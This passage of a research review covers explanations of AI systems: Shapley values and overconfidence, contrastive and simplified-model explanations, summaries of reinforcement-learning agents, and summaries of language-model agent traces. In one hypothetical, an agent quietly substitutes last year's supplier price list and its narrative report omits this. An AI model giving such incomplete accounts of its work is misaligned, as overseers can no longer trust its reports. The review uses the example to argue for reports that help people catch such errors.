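People also overestimate their understanding of ordinary objects. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, and lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One suggested reason is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts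 work together.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who used Shapley values. Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional loan website, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with cells coloured red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could also load new requests or enter an imaginary one and see the prediction.

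A moderator guided 40 people, mostly students, through the study by video call, and another 107 did it online on their own. After exploring the explanations, everyone described the model in writing and then answered eight questions about what it would predict. They rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of each fact and 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and how they interact.

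| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, only about one more than the 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

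Writing a description significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, which spent longer on it (10.9 minutes compared with 6.7). The online group stayed confident until they saw their results, and their final average rating was lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanations.

The results are good evidence that people lower their ratings, but weaker evidence that Shapley values caused the overconfidence. No group took the test without explanations, and people who had seen only predictions already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale. A poor test result might lower anyone's rating. The questions were also hard, since six of them asked people to place a prediction in the right 20-point band. A person could know which facts matter most, which is what a rating of 4 means, and still choose the wrong band.

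Six people in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show where the scores misled them. All six realised that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some built rules from a few striking cases, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another fact, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Others assumed that increasing a value would always move the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

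### Shortening by comparison

A writer can shorten an explanation without losing information by referring to something the reader already knows. "Take yesterday's route, but turn left at the church" is as complete as full directions for someone who remembers yesterday's route. This is a contrastive explanation of a whole course of action, and the reader has to supply the rest of the route from memory.

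Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, measured what people lose when an explanation leaves information out. Their participants predicted which way an agent would move from a marked square in a 20×20 maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree with a move at the end of every branch. A contrastive explanation was also a tree, but some branches ended with "same as Alice", another player whose policy participants had memorised. Alice moves up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way.

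Both kinds of tree matched the agent in at least 99% of sampled squares, so the contrastive trees left out almost nothing needed by a reader who knew Alice's policy. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant answered one question with each kind of explanation for every combination of sizes. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, which left 51 in the analysis.

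| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Rated easier | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

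When the complete tree was the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller, it did better on speed, perceived difficulty or both. Even when it was about twice as large, it was not significantly worse on any measure. No difference in accuracy was significant, although the contrastive tree scored higher in the one condition where it was shorter. With about 50 people, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage in accuracy.

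Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. Halfway through, 98% of people answered a question about the policy correctly, so they remembered it. But on half of the contrastive questions, people had to follow the tree to "same as Alice" and then work out what Alice would do. Readers in the alien experiments (by a different Narayanan) faced a similar extra step when a short name replaced a long phrase.

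The participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier. Someone who had played with Alice for months might know her next move without working it out, and the comparison would then take little effort. The trees were also small enough to fit on a screen. If a complete tree had a hundred endings, a contrastive one with ten would probably be easier, as the researchers expect. But if an agent's full policy fits in ten branches, there is little reason to make readers recall half of it.

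### When a simplified model stops matching

Researchers also shorten explanations by simplifying the system before they interpret it. A neural network's calculations involve too many numbers to inspect, so researchers study a compressed version and assume that what they learn also applies to the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption by comparing the predictions of compressed versions with the original's.

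The first task was to close brackets in the right order. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "([" the next closing bracket has to be "]". There were 20 kinds of bracket, and the 200,000 training sequences nested them at most ten deep. The small network trained on this task found the most recent open bracket in its second layer, which represented each position as a list of 32 numbers and looked for earlier positions with a matching list. This matching is called attention.

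They simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the lists varied most in a sample of 1,000 training sequences.
- They sorted the lists from the same sample into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They made the network attend only to the single best match, when it would normally spread some attention over others.

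With the first method, the compressed network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, even when it kept only four of 32 directions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed network often disagreed with it. Clustering produced the same kind of gap between familiar and unfamiliar patterns.

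On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, the original network was correct about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did worse, failing on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly, so a researcher who studied it would expect too many errors from the original. The version that attended only to the best match behaved much like the original on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so a researcher who studied that version would expect too few errors.

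Friedman and colleagues found a likely reason for the first kind of failure. The compressed lists still showed whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but they blurred the exact depth. When the compressed network made an error, it often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Whether the depth is odd or even may be enough to find the right bracket in easy sequences, which have few candidates. The discarded detail varied little in the training sample, but the original network needed it for harder sequences.

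A bus passenger could make the same mistake with the rule "there is a bus every ten minutes". The rule may be right every time she checks it from Monday to Friday, so she would need to check it on a Sunday to find out what it leaves out.

The second task was to predict the next character in computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks on about 202,000 Java functions and tested them on Java and three other programming languages. They compressed one attention component at a time. At every level of compression, the compressed networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages (*p* ≤ .005), although the test compared only three trained networks. The researchers found no such gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because nearby text gives other clues to the correct bracket.

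The loss was greatest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Compressing one component that seems to copy such names reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. Predictions of spaces and common keywords were less affected because they depend more on nearby text, where several clues can support the same answer. Copying a name requires finding one particular word.

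These networks were tiny, and the study involved no human readers. It also simplified only one component at a time, and simplifying several together might make the gaps larger. Fitting the compression to a wider range of data could shrink the gaps, as Friedman and colleagues point out, but a rare feature might still vary too little to be preserved. The results are strong evidence that a close match on familiar data doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere, but they don't establish how large the gap would be for a current language model.

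### When a short explanation is enough

A short explanation that is sometimes wrong can be more useful than a complete one that people misapply. Suppose a clerk wants to predict which claims her company's software will reject. A short rule matches the software on 95% of the claims she sees, and she applies it correctly 98% of the time. The complete rule always matches, but it is so long that she applies it correctly only 85% of the time. If we ignore mistakes that happen to produce the right answer, she correctly predicts 93.1% of decisions (0.95 × 0.98) with the short rule and 85% with the complete one.

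If she moves to a branch with different customers, where the short rule matches only 80% of decisions, her accuracy with it falls to 78.4% and the complete rule is better. The two rules give equal accuracy when the short rule matches 0.85/0.98, or about 87%, of decisions. To choose between them, the company needs to know how well the short rule matches decisions on the claims she will handle, because its match on last year's claims at another branch could be misleading.

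A short explanation can be entirely accurate if it answers a narrow question. When both switches are up, "the light would be on if the top switch were down" is true, and someone standing at the top of the stairs needs to know nothing more. It misleads her only if she takes it as a general rule about the top switch. One such sentence is often enough for someone who wants to reverse a single decision, but usually not for someone who has to predict or audit the system.

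The time a reader has also matters. The Minecraft novices, who had to build while they read, did better with a one-line status display than with the full decision trees.

### Adding the detail back

Layered explanations start with a short version and let readers ask for more. In the switch example, the second layer could add only that, when both switches are up, neither switch alone changes the expected output, but the two together change it by −0.5.

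These numbers and the overall average are enough to recover the whole system. When the bottom switch is up, the expected output is still 0.5. This is the average of the output with both switches up, which is 0, and the output with only the bottom switch up, which must therefore be 1. By the same reasoning, the output is 1 when only the top switch is up. The four outputs must add up to 2 for the overall average to be 0.5, so the output is 0 when both switches are down.

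As systems grow, designers have to be more selective about which joint effects they show. Seven facts form 21 pairs and 99 larger combinations, and a second layer that listed them all would be as hard to use as the complete explanation. A designer could show only the largest joint effects, or only those involving a fact the reader has asked about.

There is little direct evidence that layering helps. Mindlin, Robrecht and Cimiano argue that dialogue, in which people ask for the information they want, should work better than a fixed explanation or a dashboard. They also note that researchers often evaluate interactive systems by user satisfaction. But a reader who overestimates her understanding may be satisfied with the first layer.

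The loan table in Chromik and colleagues' study was already layered. Colours showed the overall picture, pointing at a cell showed its number, and entering an imaginary borrower let people test how facts combined. People still answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly. The moderated group explored for longer than the online group (9.8 minutes against 3.8) and had a smaller average error (1.07 bands against 1.22). The extra exploration may have helped, but the groups also came from different populations, and only one had a moderator.

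The comments of the six people who thought aloud suggest that readers look further when they see a sign that there is something to find. The six often started with a cell whose colour didn't fit the pattern, copied that borrower into the simulator and changed one fact at a time. When nothing looks odd, readers may not use a button marked "more detail".

The first layer should therefore list any omission that could change an answer. For the light, it could add "the effect of each switch depends on the other". A sentence may explain this better than another chart. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* reports that even machine learning experts have trouble interpreting charts of Shapley values, and that combining visual cues with written reasons helps people understand them.

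The light offers an easy way to test whether such a warning works. All participants would see the scores for when both switches are up, and half would also see the added sentence and a button for the joint effect. Everyone would then predict what happens when both switches go down. People who treat the scores as separate effects will expect the light to come on, so their answers would reveal a misunderstanding that a satisfaction rating could miss.

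## Explaining agents that act over many steps

A light with two switches has four possible states, so a complete explanation of it fits in a sentence. An agent that plays a game or delivers parcels faces far more situations than anyone could list, and its action in one situation may also depend on something it expects to happen much later.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a prediction

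Most of the agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive rewards or penalties, and gradually learn which actions lead to the most reward over time. Many of them store what they have learned as Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is an estimate of all the reward that will follow from it:

*Q* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after that, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* at 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps after the next one adds about 35.

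An agent can act well by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value, but that value doesn't show where the reward comes from. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh et al., 2022) gives an example in which an agent can go up or down around an obstacle. Going up has an average value of 9.85 and going down 9.69, so it goes up. The agent avoids the lower path because it passes close to dangerous objects, but nobody could work that out from the two numbers.

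The number of situations is a problem even in small games. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) uses a version of the arcade game Frogger in which the frog sees only the nearest thing in each of four directions, and each thing is one of six kinds. That still allows up to 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, each with its own best move. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move at once, and a single turn has an estimated 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of moves.

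Diplomacy also shows why several agents are harder to explain than one. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) describes a turn in which Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople while attacking Venice. The move's success depends on what the other players do in the same turn. The move also signals to Turkey that Austria may be a friend and to Italy that Austria is an enemy, which affects later turns. An explanation that covered only Austria's immediate gain would miss much of the reason for the move.

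### Building a policy summary

Since nobody can read the agent's choice for every situation, a policy summary usually shows a few selected moments. Sequeira and Gervasio built theirs as short videos, in the following steps:

1. The agent plays many games while a program counts how often each situation arises, what the agent does in it and what happens next.
2. The program scores every situation for how interesting it is.
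3. It cuts a clip around each of the highest-scoring moments, with equal time before and after, until it has used up a fixed budget of clips.
4. Once the budget is full, a new clip can replace an old one if that makes the set more varied. The program measures how different each pair of clips is, and keeps the set with the largest product of its greatest and smallest differences.
5. It fades each clip in and out, because viewers in early trials couldn't always tell which moment the clip was about.

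The result depends mostly on the second step. An earlier system called Highlights scored a situation by the gap between the Q-values of the available actions. A frog about to step in front of a lorry scores highly, because one move is much worse than the others, while a frog on an empty strip of grass scores close to zero. Sequeira and Gervasio added several other scores:

- Frequency picks out the situations that the agent meets most often or least often.
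- Certainty measures how consistently the agent acts. If it takes each of *N* possible actions with probability *p*, the score is −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *N*. A frog that always jumps north in some situation scores 0, one that jumps north and south equally often scores 0.5, and one that picks all four directions equally often scores 1.
- Value picks out high points, where no situation that can come next is better, and low points, where none is worse.
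- Sequences run from a low point to a high point, so the viewer sees how the agent gets out of trouble.

### Where the selection misleads

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the videos by asking people to judge what different frogs were good and bad at. Videos of only good moments or only bad ones could give people false expectations. Videos of frequent and infrequent situations gave a fairer picture of overall ability, and a short sequence from a low point to a high point could convey a frog's strategy accurately.

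The frogs' records over 2,000 games show how a one-sided selection could go wrong:

| Frog | Average level reached | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned for the game | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Sees cars from too far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Trained with a huge penalty for drowning | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

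The best frog drowned most often because it crossed the river most often. The frog with the huge penalty never drowned, but it never finished a level. A video of river deaths would make the best player look reckless and would leave out the worst player.

Another weakness of a score based on Q-values is that it relies on the agent's own estimates. Suppose a frog has wrongly learned that all four moves are about equally good when a lorry is coming. The gap between its Q-values is then small, so the program leaves out the moment a developer most needs to see.

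No selection method can show what the agent does in a situation it has never met. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested people's predictions of what an agent would do in such a situation.

### Two small grid worlds

Frost and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a simple world of four connected rooms. During training, the agent always started in the same room. It learned to reach the goal from there, but it usually failed when it started in a different room.

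To reveal this, Frost and colleagues paused the agent partway through a run, had a second program steer it to another part of the building, and then let it continue by itself. They call the resulting videos counterfactual trajectories because they show what the agent would do if it were somewhere else. The second program walks the agent to the new location instead of placing it there directly, which guarantees that the agent could reach it.

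Each online worker watched ten videos of one kind, showing counterfactual trajectories, randomly chosen runs, or runs containing critical states, where the agent strongly favoured one action. The workers then answered ten questions about the agent in a new starting room. In the first task, they picked which of three possible continuations of a run came from the agent. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

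| Videos | Picked the right continuation | Predicted success or failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36.4% | 69.0% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |

The counterfactual trajectories were significantly better in the first task, but there was no significant difference in the second. Each group in the first task had only ten people.

People who saw counterfactual trajectories did about as well in the first task as they would have by guessing, which would have given 33.3%. The other two groups did far worse. They had watched the agent succeed from its usual room, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that participants tended to assume an agent that did well in one place would do well everywhere. The main benefit of the counterfactual videos was probably that they didn't encourage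 this mistake.

The second task has a similar problem. Each of its two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "it will fail" would have scored about 75%, higher than any group did.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also used a small grid world, built with the MiniGrid toolkit, but they explained the agent in words. Alongside the agent, they trained a separate model for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. Each model learns how strongly its source affects the agent at each point on the map. When a person asks why the agent didn't go the other way, the program compares the average influence of each source along the two paths. It then fills in a sentence to explain, for example, that the lower path passes near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

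In the study, 81 participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down in three mazes. Some of the coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. After each participant's first prediction, the program set the dangerous shape so that the prediction was always wrong. Some participants then saw an explanation and others did not, and all of them predicted the agent's path in two more mazes where the same shape was dangerous.

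| Explanation | Both predictions right |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence about rewards and dangers | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 66.7% |
| Heat map of values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant. The paper reports three degrees of freedom for the test, which would make its statistic non-significant, but the difference is significant in a simple comparison of the two groups (18 of 21 people against 11 of 20).

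The sentence had a large advantage in this test because it stated the one fact people needed to predict the next two paths, which was the shape to avoid. People with the heat map had to infer that fact from a grid of numbers. More than half of those with no explanation inferred it just from watching the agent. The study is therefore good evidence for telling people the relevant fact in plain words, but it doesn't show that they could follow a longer plan.

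### A simple strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used a more complex setting, a war game they wrote in which an agent controlled a tank. Each turn, the agent had to attack something in one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies took damage. The 124 participants were students with no training in AI, and most had played strategy games.

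The study used two kinds of explanation. A saliency map is a heat map that shows which parts of the game most affect the agent's estimates. Reward bars split each Q-value into its sources:

*Q* = *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Q*₆

Each term is the future reward the agent expects from one source, such as destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones. If the agent rates an attack at 90, the bars might show that this combines 130 points for damage to an enemy with −40 for damage to allies, a tradeoff that is not visible in the total.

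Of four groups of people, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 turns, people predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (*p* = .005). Neither explanation had a significant effect by itself when Anderson and colleagues compared the groups individually. But when they pooled the groups, the half of the sample that saw reward bars, with or without maps, did better than the half that didn't (*p* = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (*p* = .086). The reward bars may therefore account for much of the improvement among people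 who saw both.

The scoring may also have favoured the reward bars. One of the four main ideas that earned marks was that the agent tries to maximize its score. This is close to what the bars display, so a person could earn those marks by repeating the display. Of the 46 people who wrote this idea, 36 had seen the bars.

Other findings are harder to explain in this way. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own allies at random, and it learned to predict the resulting penalties. It still predicted them after training, when it attacked allies only if it had no other choice. All eight people who noticed this flaw had seen reward bars. By contrast, 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die had seen saliency maps.

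Better descriptions didn't lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 turns, and in three turns the people with both explanations made the worst predictions while those with neither made the best. In one of these turns, people with no explanation could simply guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, and they were often right. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

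People who had both explanations also needed more time than the amount of material would suggest. At every turn, their extra time was greater than the extra time for maps alone plus the extra time for bars alone. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Readers of two explanations have to understand each one and also work out how they fit together.

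### Identifying an agent's goal

Predicting an agent's next move is a limited test of whether someone understands it, because its training rewards what it achieves over a whole game. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify the agent's goal instead. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts these make edible, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible.

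Each of 100 people saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and the person chose one of the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goals identified |
| --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
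| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that covered the future did better than the two that covered only the next action, but only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The chart of expected rewards did well mainly for the agent that was trying to die (50.5%). That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a reader could recognise it from the minus signs alone. For the other three goals, the chart averaged about 30%.

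With the sentence about the next action, people identified the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time. Their apparent success with this one goal was probably partly luck, because they chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions with this explanation, whatever the agent was doing.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. One possible reason is that a map shows which objects matter to an agent but not how they matter. An agent running away from a ghost and an agent running towards it would both be sensitive to where the ghost is.

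The explanations in this comparison differed in medium as well as in how far ahead they extended, so the video may have done best partly because it was a video. The study also had no group that simply watched the agent continue playing from the moment in question. Such a clip takes almost no effort to produce and might reveal the goal just as well. Towers helped develop three of the four methods, which could have biased the comparison, although one of those three scored barely above chance.

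### Crafting games and a failed recipe

Alabdulkarim and colleagues moved their written explanations from MiniGrid to Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, to test whether the method would work with a longer plan. The MiniGrid agent had two sources of reward, while the Crafter agent, whose goal was to find a diamond, had 15 models of influence, covering tasks such as collecting iron, making a pickaxe and staying healthy.

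The only test reported for Crafter was an automated test of faithfulness. Over nine runs, it added up the influences at each step and compared the total with the agent's own estimate of its situation. The two differed by an average of about 3%. This is good evidence that the models tracked the agent's estimates, but the test did not measure whether a person could use the explanations. The explanations also differed from those in MiniGrid, which compared two whole paths. In Crafter, they described the strongest influences over the next few steps.

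Some of the same researchers did test people in a modified version of Crafter. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, then secretly changed the kitchen so that the agents failed. Participants had to work out what had changed.

The explanation is a picture of the kitchen as it would have to be for the agent to succeed. The program starts from the action the agent should have taken. A world model, which predicts how each action changes the surroundings, gives the result of that action. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works backwards from the result to the scene that would have come before it. If the picture has a stove where the real kitchen has an empty space, the missing stove probably caused the failure.

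All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four still images from it. For 37 participants, each image came with a generated picture. All participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change to the kitchen | Right with pictures | Right without pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
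| Moved a needed object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a needed object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The gain was large and statistically clear in all four cases, and people with pictures took about as long as those without (3.6 and 3.7 minutes per failure). Together, these findings make this the strongest result among the studies of single agents.

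Its design still made the task easier than real fault-finding. Singh and colleagues chose the still images and always included the moment when the agent first went off course. Someone investigating a real failure would have to find that moment. The researchers also deliberately trained each agent on a single unchanging kitchen, so the pictures were probably close to copies of that kitchen, and participants could look for differences between the two images. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much. With an agent trained in many kitchens, there would be no single layout to compare against.

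### Teams without a shared plan

In a decentralised team, each agent chooses its own actions and sees only what is near it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed a summary for such teams. Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and then carries out a victim, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps robot 1 with the victim. The summary is a diagram, which a program builds as follows:

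1. It makes a box for each task and adds the names of the robots that did it. The box for the victim has both names.
2. It draws an arrow from each robot's task to the same robot's next task. Arrows therefore run from the rubble to the victim and from the fire to the victim.
3. It deletes any arrow that the others already imply. If arrows run from A to B and from B to C, one from A to C adds nothing.

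No arrow connects the rubble and fire tasks because neither robot's record shows which came first. A reader can see that the robots cooperated and that the order of the first two tasks is unknown.

Twenty people answered questions about a team of robots, such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. They answered an average of 4.25 out of six correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate flowchart for each robot (*p* ≤ .01). People had to compare several flowcharts to find out which robots worked together. The flowcharts could also mislead them, since the most likely sequence for each robot alone may not combine into the most likely plan for the team.

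The improvement may come partly from how the information was presented. Participants saw a table of who did what and a list of rules about the order of tasks, rather than the diagrams themselves. The list makes it easy to answer a question about whether one task must come before another.

In a second study, 21 people read explanations that answered questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. The new explanations separated what must happen from what may happen, while the older ones listed only what must happen. People made significantly better predictions with the new explanations for all three types of question. Both studies compared two kinds of explanation, and neither included a group that got no explanation.

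Each diagram covers a single run, so explaining a team that behaves differently each time takes many diagrams. Participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. But when Boggess and colleagues simulated nine robots with seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams. In that setting, the three "most frequent" plans would each have occurred once, and the summary would omit the other 97.

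When agents compete as well as cooperate, the explanation also has to cover how the players' interests relate to each other. To explain a move, Orner and colleagues simulate the next turn many times with that move fixed while the other players act as they normally would. The average result for each player shows whom the move helps and whom it harms. They then repeat the simulations without fixing the move and calculate how closely each pair of players' results rise and fall together. A strong positive correlation suggests that the two have reasons to cooperate, and a strong negative one that they are rivals. Orner and colleagues report that these explanations were useful to people in Diplomacy and in a second, simpler game.

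### Whether complexity made the difference

People did little better than chance with the best explanations in the four-room world, but the generated pictures more than doubled accuracy in the coffee-making game. This difference doesn't show that explanations help more in richer worlds, because the studies also differ in the kind of explanation, the question and what the comparison group saw.

None of these user studies made the world more complex in steps while keeping the explanation the same. Alabdulkarim and colleagues came closest by using one method in two worlds, but they changed the form of the explanation and reported results from people in only one of those worlds. Singh and colleagues kept the explanation fixed across four failures of varying difficulty, but the kitchen stayed the same size and the plan stayed about the same length.

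Simulations by Boggess and colleagues show what such an experiment might find. They generated explanations of when robots do a task in several settings and counted the conditions in each. With nine robots and seven tasks, the explanation had nine definite conditions and two possible ones. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, it had no definite conditions and 153 possible ones, because the robots worked so independently that the order of tasks was almost never certain. Reading that 153 things "may" need to happen first would teach a person very little. The same method produced both explanations, but only the first is short enough for most people to use.

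To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers could borrow the design of the earlier maze studies. For example, participants could predict the behavior of the Ms. Pacman agents in mazes of three sizes, with and without the video. If the video's advantage shrank as the maze grew, complexity would be a likely cause.

### Agents built on language models

Language models can also act over many steps by sending messages, running commands and reading the results. Orner and colleagues explained the behaviour of such agents in a game about three robbers. The robbers, all played by GPT-4, exchange private messages and then each declare the other two innocent or guilty. The researchers gave the robbers different characters, such as a con artist and an honest person who hates lies.

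One explanation from Orner and colleagues shows what the other players will probably do in response to a move. In Diplomacy, a program can find the most common replies by counting them, but two messages in ordinary language are rarely identical. Orner and colleagues therefore had the model write its reply by choosing the most likely next word each time, and they warn that this can give an incorrect explanation. Suppose a robber tells the truth in 10% of simulations, always in the same words, and lies in the other 90%, each time in different words. The most common message is then the honest one, even though the robber usually lies. Grouping the messages by meaning before counting them would avoid this problem.

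Many language-model agents do practical jobs, such as fixing software, and leave an execution trace, a record of every message, command and result. Much of a trace is already in words, so its main difficulty is length. One way to shorten it is to start with a structured report that has an entry for each stage of the job, giving the aim, what the agent did, the result and where the stage appears in the trace. A short narrative can then summarize the whole job.

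Narratives and itemized reports have different weaknesses. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to update her prices. At step 140 of 300, it can't open the supplier's new price list, so it uses last year's. She might read in a narrative that the agent updated 412 prices from the supplier's list and that every price passed its checks. Both statements are true, and she would have no reason to look further. An itemized report that included the file's name and date would let her notice the mistake if she read that entry.

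Showing her selected steps instead would have the same problems as policy summaries. Ten steps chosen at random from 300 would include step 140 only about 3% of the time. Choosing the steps where the agent expressed doubt would also miss it if the agent treated the old list as good enough. The report should also draw on the recorded commands and results, because an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake will describe its work as correct.

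None of the user studies described here tested whether reports or narratives help people catch errors in long runs, and the existing evidence is mixed. The generated pictures in the coffee study helped people find faults, but only after the researchers had picked out the right moment. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help.

In a direct test, researchers would plant errors at known steps in long traces and give each group of reviewers either the full trace, a structured report with links to the steps, or a narrative. Some of the reports and narratives should omit the error, as real ones sometimes will. The researchers could then measure how many errors each group found, how many correct steps it wrongly flagged, and how long it took. If reviewers with narratives finished first but missed the errors their narratives omitted,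 they would have saved time by checking less.

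## Whether people prefer the explanations that help them

A shop owner who can choose between a narrative and an itemized report of her agent's work will probably choose the one she likes better. If people tend to like the explanations that help them, a designer can find out which to offer by asking them. Much of the psychological research on satisfying explanations concerns whether people prefer simple or complex ones, and its findings conflict.

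### Aliens and population growth

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, treated explanations with fewer causes as simpler. Her participants diagnosed an alien that had sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots, so the alien could have either Tritchet's alone or both Morad's and Humel. According to Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, participants consistently favoured the single disease, even when the pair was more probable.

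Johnson, Valenti and Keil repeated the task with 66 people in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (2019), telling them that each disease always causes its symptoms. The average answer was −3.81 on a scale from −5 for the single disease to 5 for the pair. Accounts differ on how probable the pair had to be before people accepted it in the original experiments. Johnson and colleagues write that it had to be at least four times as probable as the single disease, while Lim and Oppenheimer write that it had to be ten times as probable.

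Ten years after Lombrozo's paper, other psychologists found the opposite preference with everyday questions. They asked 90 people to rate answers to six questions, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer to that question was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine. A third combined the first two. Each person saw one of the three answers to each question, and 75 of the 90 gave higher average ratings to the combined answers than to the single ones.

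The joined answers were also about twice as long, so people may have liked the extra information rather than the extra causes. The joined answers were significantly better than the more popular of the two single answers on only three of the six questions.

The two tasks also differ in that the alien's doctor has to choose between rival diagnoses, while a reader of the answers about China can accept every reason offered. People may not have considered whether the reasons were true. One answer listed a falling death rate as one cause of China's growth, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. If two independent reasons each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 64%. The longer answer is therefore more likely to contain a mistake, although it is also more likely to include the real cause.

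### Prior probability and fit

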